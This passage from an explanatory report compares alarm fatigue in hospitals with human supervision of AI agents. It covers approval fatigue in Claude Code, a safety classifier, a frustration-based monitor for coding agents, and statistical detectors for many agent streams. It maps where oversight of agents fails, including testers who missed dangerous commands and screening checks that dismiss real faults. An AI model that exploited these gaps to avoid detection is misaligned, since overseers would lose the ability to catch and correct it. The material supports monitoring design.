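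The evidence is less certain on how much frequent alarms slow people down. Only two of the 32 studies in the review compared alarm load with response time. On an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to reach those with the fewest, but false alarms had no measurable effect. In a children's hospital, nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours.

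A later study, also led by Christopher Bonafide, did not find that effect, as Bortz (2017) reports in *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition*. But response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Bonafide and his colleagues suggest that years of exposure to needless alarms may matter more than exposure in the last two hours.

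Staff also seem to prioritize the most urgent alarms. In Bonafide's later study, nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and other alarms in 10.4 minutes. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and milder ones after 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to severe alarms by one second, while only about five extra alarms an hour slowed the response to milder ones by the same amount. The researchers couldn't tell which alarms were false.

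Alarms can go unanswered for reasons other than fatigue. In one study, nine nurses chose not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because the situation was reassuring, for example when a medical team was already in the room (*Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms*, Becker's Hospital Review). But *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

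Official guidance for hospitals sets no maximum alarm rate. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which apply to the US hospitals it accredits, require each hospital to identify its most important alarms and decide who may change their limits or turn them off.

### People who supervise AI agents

The best evidence on agents comes from permission requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

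Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

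An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Letting either the tester or the classifier block a command would have stopped 89.6%, so the human review added almost nothing.

The testers had less at stake than real users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. The decline over a session may partly reflect differences between people, if those who clicked through requests fastest saw the most of them. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Even so, real users could do much better than the testers' 13.6% detection rate and still miss most dangerous commands.

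The hospital findings apply only partly to groups of agents. A nurse can look at the patient, but a person who receives an alarm about a group's joint behaviour has to search the logs of many agents and may not know what to look for, so each false alarm probably takes longer to check. Hospital monitors also mark severe alarms with a distinct sound, while the dangerous command in the experiment arrived in the same form as the harmless ones. This difference may partly explain why the nurses responded quickly to severe alarms while the testers did poorly, and is a reason to rank alarms about agents by severity.

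Permission requests aren't quite alarms either, because the software sends them for routine actions. People might pay more attention to a rarer signal that something has changed. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly people respond to statistical alarms about groups of agents.

### A memory that fades in seconds

Some monitors produce too many alarms because of how they handle time. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) studied a monitor that tracks a number called "frustration" for a single coding agent. Errors and other signs of trouble raise the number, and between actions its excess over a baseline of 0.1 halves every 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm at every action where the number is at least 0.7.

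Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging runs, each 25 to 59 actions long, and varied only the time between actions. The table compares the original rule with one that alarms only when the number crosses 0.7 from below and can't alarm again until the number falls below 0.5. Engineers call this use of two limits hysteresis.

| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached 0.7 | Median alarms per run, original rule | Median alarms per run, upward crossings only |
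|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The agent does the same things in every row. At one action per second, a number at 0.7 loses only 0.003 before the next action, while the average action adds 0.015 to 0.036, so the number keeps climbing and stays high. At one action per minute, it loses 0.145 between actions, far more than the average action adds, so it hardly ever reaches the limit. If the switch between these two patterns comes where the loss equals the gain, it should come when actions are 5.6 to 13.4 seconds apart, depending on the run. These predictions are the right order of magnitude, but only 8 of the 20 fell within the observed range for their run.

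Modgil also built a simple counter that adds 0.15 for each error and has the same 150-second half-life as the emotional model. The counter alarmed constantly when no time passed between actions and never reached its limit when actions were 60 seconds or more apart, so the emotional model isn't the cause of the problem.

A CUSUM on the same errors behaved identically at every pace, because it subtracts its allowance once per observation, however much time passes between observations. But it still fired 26 times. Its allowance was 0.1 errors per action, and the agents' error rates ranged from 0.09 to 0.64, so in most runs the sum tended to climb from the start. When the sum started at zero, two errors with at most eight successful actions between them were enough for an alarm, and nothing reset the sum afterwards. The operator therefore still needs a realistic baseline and a rule for what happens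 after an alarm.

Raising an alarm only when the number crosses 0.7 from below cut the median number of alarms for fast agents from 18 to 1, and never produced more than three in any condition. In a live run of 32 actions, the original rule was in alarm for 25 of them, while the new rule fired once. But the change doesn't help with slow agents, for which both rules rarely fire because the number seldom reaches 0.7.

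To find out which rows apply in practice, Modgil timed five live runs. The median interval was 1.53 seconds, which puts the monitor in constant alarm. The second version of the paper narrows this finding and corrects two other errors:

- The first version said that real coding agents in general work at this pace. The timed runs used one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, on small projects. A companion paper found that stronger models in a commercial tool act more slowly, and that in their shorter sessions the monitor received too little evidence to get stuck in alarm.
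- The timings came from a script written for the study, not from Claude Code's logging feature as first stated. The numbers didn't change.
- The first version reported a correlation of 0.53 between the intervals at which the emotional model and the simple counter switched from constant alarm to silence. This merely reflected that both depend on the error rate. With the error rate held constant, the correlation is −0.007.

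The study began as a correction. Modgil had previously reported constant alarms and attributed them to frustration building up faster than it faded. An audit then showed that the software had recorded zero seconds between actions, so the frustration had not faded at all.

Reducing the number of alarms did not improve their timing. In one run, at least two of three human annotators would have intervened at each of nine moments. The new triggers matched only two of these, and both matches came from a trigger that fired so often that some were likely luck. One run is little evidence. The annotators also agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance, so there may be no single right moment to intervene.

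### Fewer alarms, longer delays

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. To reduce the false alarms from 27 a minute to one a day, each of the 10,000 charts needs an ARL of 14.4 million. For a shift of one standard deviation, this increases a CUSUM's detection delay from about 10 observations to about 31. A Shewhart chart would need about 180,000 observations to detect the same shift. In the example with rare changes, raising the ARL from 1,000 to 100,000 makes half of all alarms true and adds about nine observations to the CUSUM's delay. These figures assume that the ARLs are accurate, which they often aren't when the operator has estimated the baseline.

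Hysteresis doesn't delay the first alarm, but a second fault triggers no new alarm if it begins while the first fault is still keeping the measurement high. Someone who misses the only alarm also gets no reminder unless the software keeps that alarm active, as with BOCPD.

Another option is to sound an alarm only if the abnormal reading lasts. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A 30-second wait would have removed most of them and delayed the rest by 30 seconds. Paine and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which lowering the alarm limit for blood oxygen from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but patients had more episodes of low oxygen. The researchers calculated that a 15-second wait at the 90% limit would have removed about as many alarms, but it would have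 delayed detection of sudden, severe drops.

The same idea on a three-sigma chart is to raise an alarm only after two readings in a row fall outside the limits. If the readings are independent, this raises the ARL from 370 to about 137,000, and the mean delay in detecting a jump of three standard deviations from two observations to six. Widening the limits to reach the same ARL would raise the delay to about 14 observations. The advantage shrinks when successive readings are correlated, because one false reading makes the next more likely.

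### One alarm for one cause

An update to a model that all 1,000 agents share could set off thousands of charts at once, but the operator needs only one alert. Software can group alarms that arrive close together from agents with the same model, tool or task. Collecting related alarms over five observations before alerting the operator delays the alert by up to five observations. Grouping may also hide an unrelated fault among the other alarms.

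The operator can instead pool the evidence before any alarm sounds, for example with Mei's sum of CUSUMs, which has one threshold and one ARL for the whole group. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, found in simulations that pooled detectors usually raised an alarm sooner than detectors that also had to identify the affected streams, especially when many streams changed. For widespread changes, pooling can therefore reduce both the number of alarms and the delay, but someone still has to find out which agents changed.

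### Limiting the share of false alarms

When the operator does need to know which streams have changed, a natural goal is to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flagged streams that haven't changed. The FDR matters more than the ARL to the people who answer alarms. An FDR of 5% means that, on average, one in 20 flagged streams is a false alarm that wastes their time.

No detector with a finite ARL can keep the FDR below 100% in every situation. Even if no stream ever changes, the detector will eventually raise an alarm, and an operator who acts on that first alarm will find that every flagged stream is a false detection. Earlier methods avoided this by raising their thresholds over time, but Halme and Koivunen point out that this can cause very long delays in detecting late changes.

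Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead let the permitted FDR grow with the expected length of monitoring. For K streams, a period of at most H observations and a tolerated FDR of q, the detector works as follows:

1. Keep a separate e-detector for each stream, which adds up the wealth of bettors against "no change".
2. At each step, sort the streams by total wealth, from largest to smallest.
3. Find the largest number r for which the r-th total is at least KH/(qr).
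4. Flag the top r streams.

With 100 streams, 400 observations and an FDR of 5%, the statistic for a stream that stands out alone has to reach 800,000. If ten streams stand out together, each needs to reach only 80,000. The threshold can be lower because one false alarm would then be 10% of the flagged streams rather than all of them.

The table gives results for 100 independent Gaussian streams, some of which shift by half a standard deviation at observation 101. The delay is the mean number of observations until the detector flags 80% of the changed streams at the same time. The Bonferroni rule applies the same threshold of 800,000 to every stream, regardless of how many appear to have changed.

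| Method | Chance of any false alarm in 400 observations without a change | Delay, 10 streams change | Delay, 50 streams change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, no allowance for their number | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| FDR control | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| Bonferroni rule | 3% | 104 | 112 |

FDR control takes 24 more observations than separate charts to detect a change when ten streams change, and 9 more when fifty do. When only one agent fails, it is no faster than the Bonferroni rule because the threshold is the same. Monitoring for 40,000 observations instead of 400 multiplies the threshold by 100, which adds roughly 37 observations to the detection delay for a shift of this size.

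An older method limits the false discovery rate (FDR) to 5% at any time fixed in advance, yet it still raised a false alarm within 400 observations in 91% of runs without a change. Operators act when an alarm sounds, so they need the stronger guarantee that the limit holds at that moment.

Interacting agents may not meet the guarantee's conditions, however. The guarantee allows streams to depend on one another, but it requires the bets on an unchanged stream to stay fair even after other streams have changed. If one agent starts sending bad data to its neighbours, their measurements change too, and the detector may flag them all. The neighbours' streams have changed, so these alarms aren't statistically false, but a person looking for the source would still have to check every one. The guarantee also covers only the streams flagged at the time of the report, so a list of every stream ever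 flagged could contain a larger share of false alarms.

### A second check before calling a person

An automatic check can screen each alarm before a person sees it. Dubey tested a language-model judge that caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. If it performed the same way in the example with 100 false alarms for each true one, about 5 false alarms and 0.55 true ones would reach a person for each real change. About one alarm in ten would then be real instead of one in a hundred, and people would have about 95% fewer alarms to review.

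The check takes little time, but it would dismiss 45% of the true alarms. If the CUSUM restarts after each dismissal, a lasting shift of one standard deviation triggers another alarm after about 10 observations, and the check runs again. If the check's errors are independent, these dismissals add about 9 observations to the average delay. But a check that wrongly dismisses a fault once will probably do so again, and some faults might never reach a person.

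After Anthropic's classifier blocks an agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An operator could use a similar rule for dismissed alarms and call a person whenever one chart alarms three times within 100 observations, whatever the result of the check. A person would then be called about a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 32 observations on average, even if the check dismissed every alarm. On a chart with an ARL of 1,000 and independent false alarms, fewer than 1% of false alarms would be followed by two more soon enough to trigger a call.
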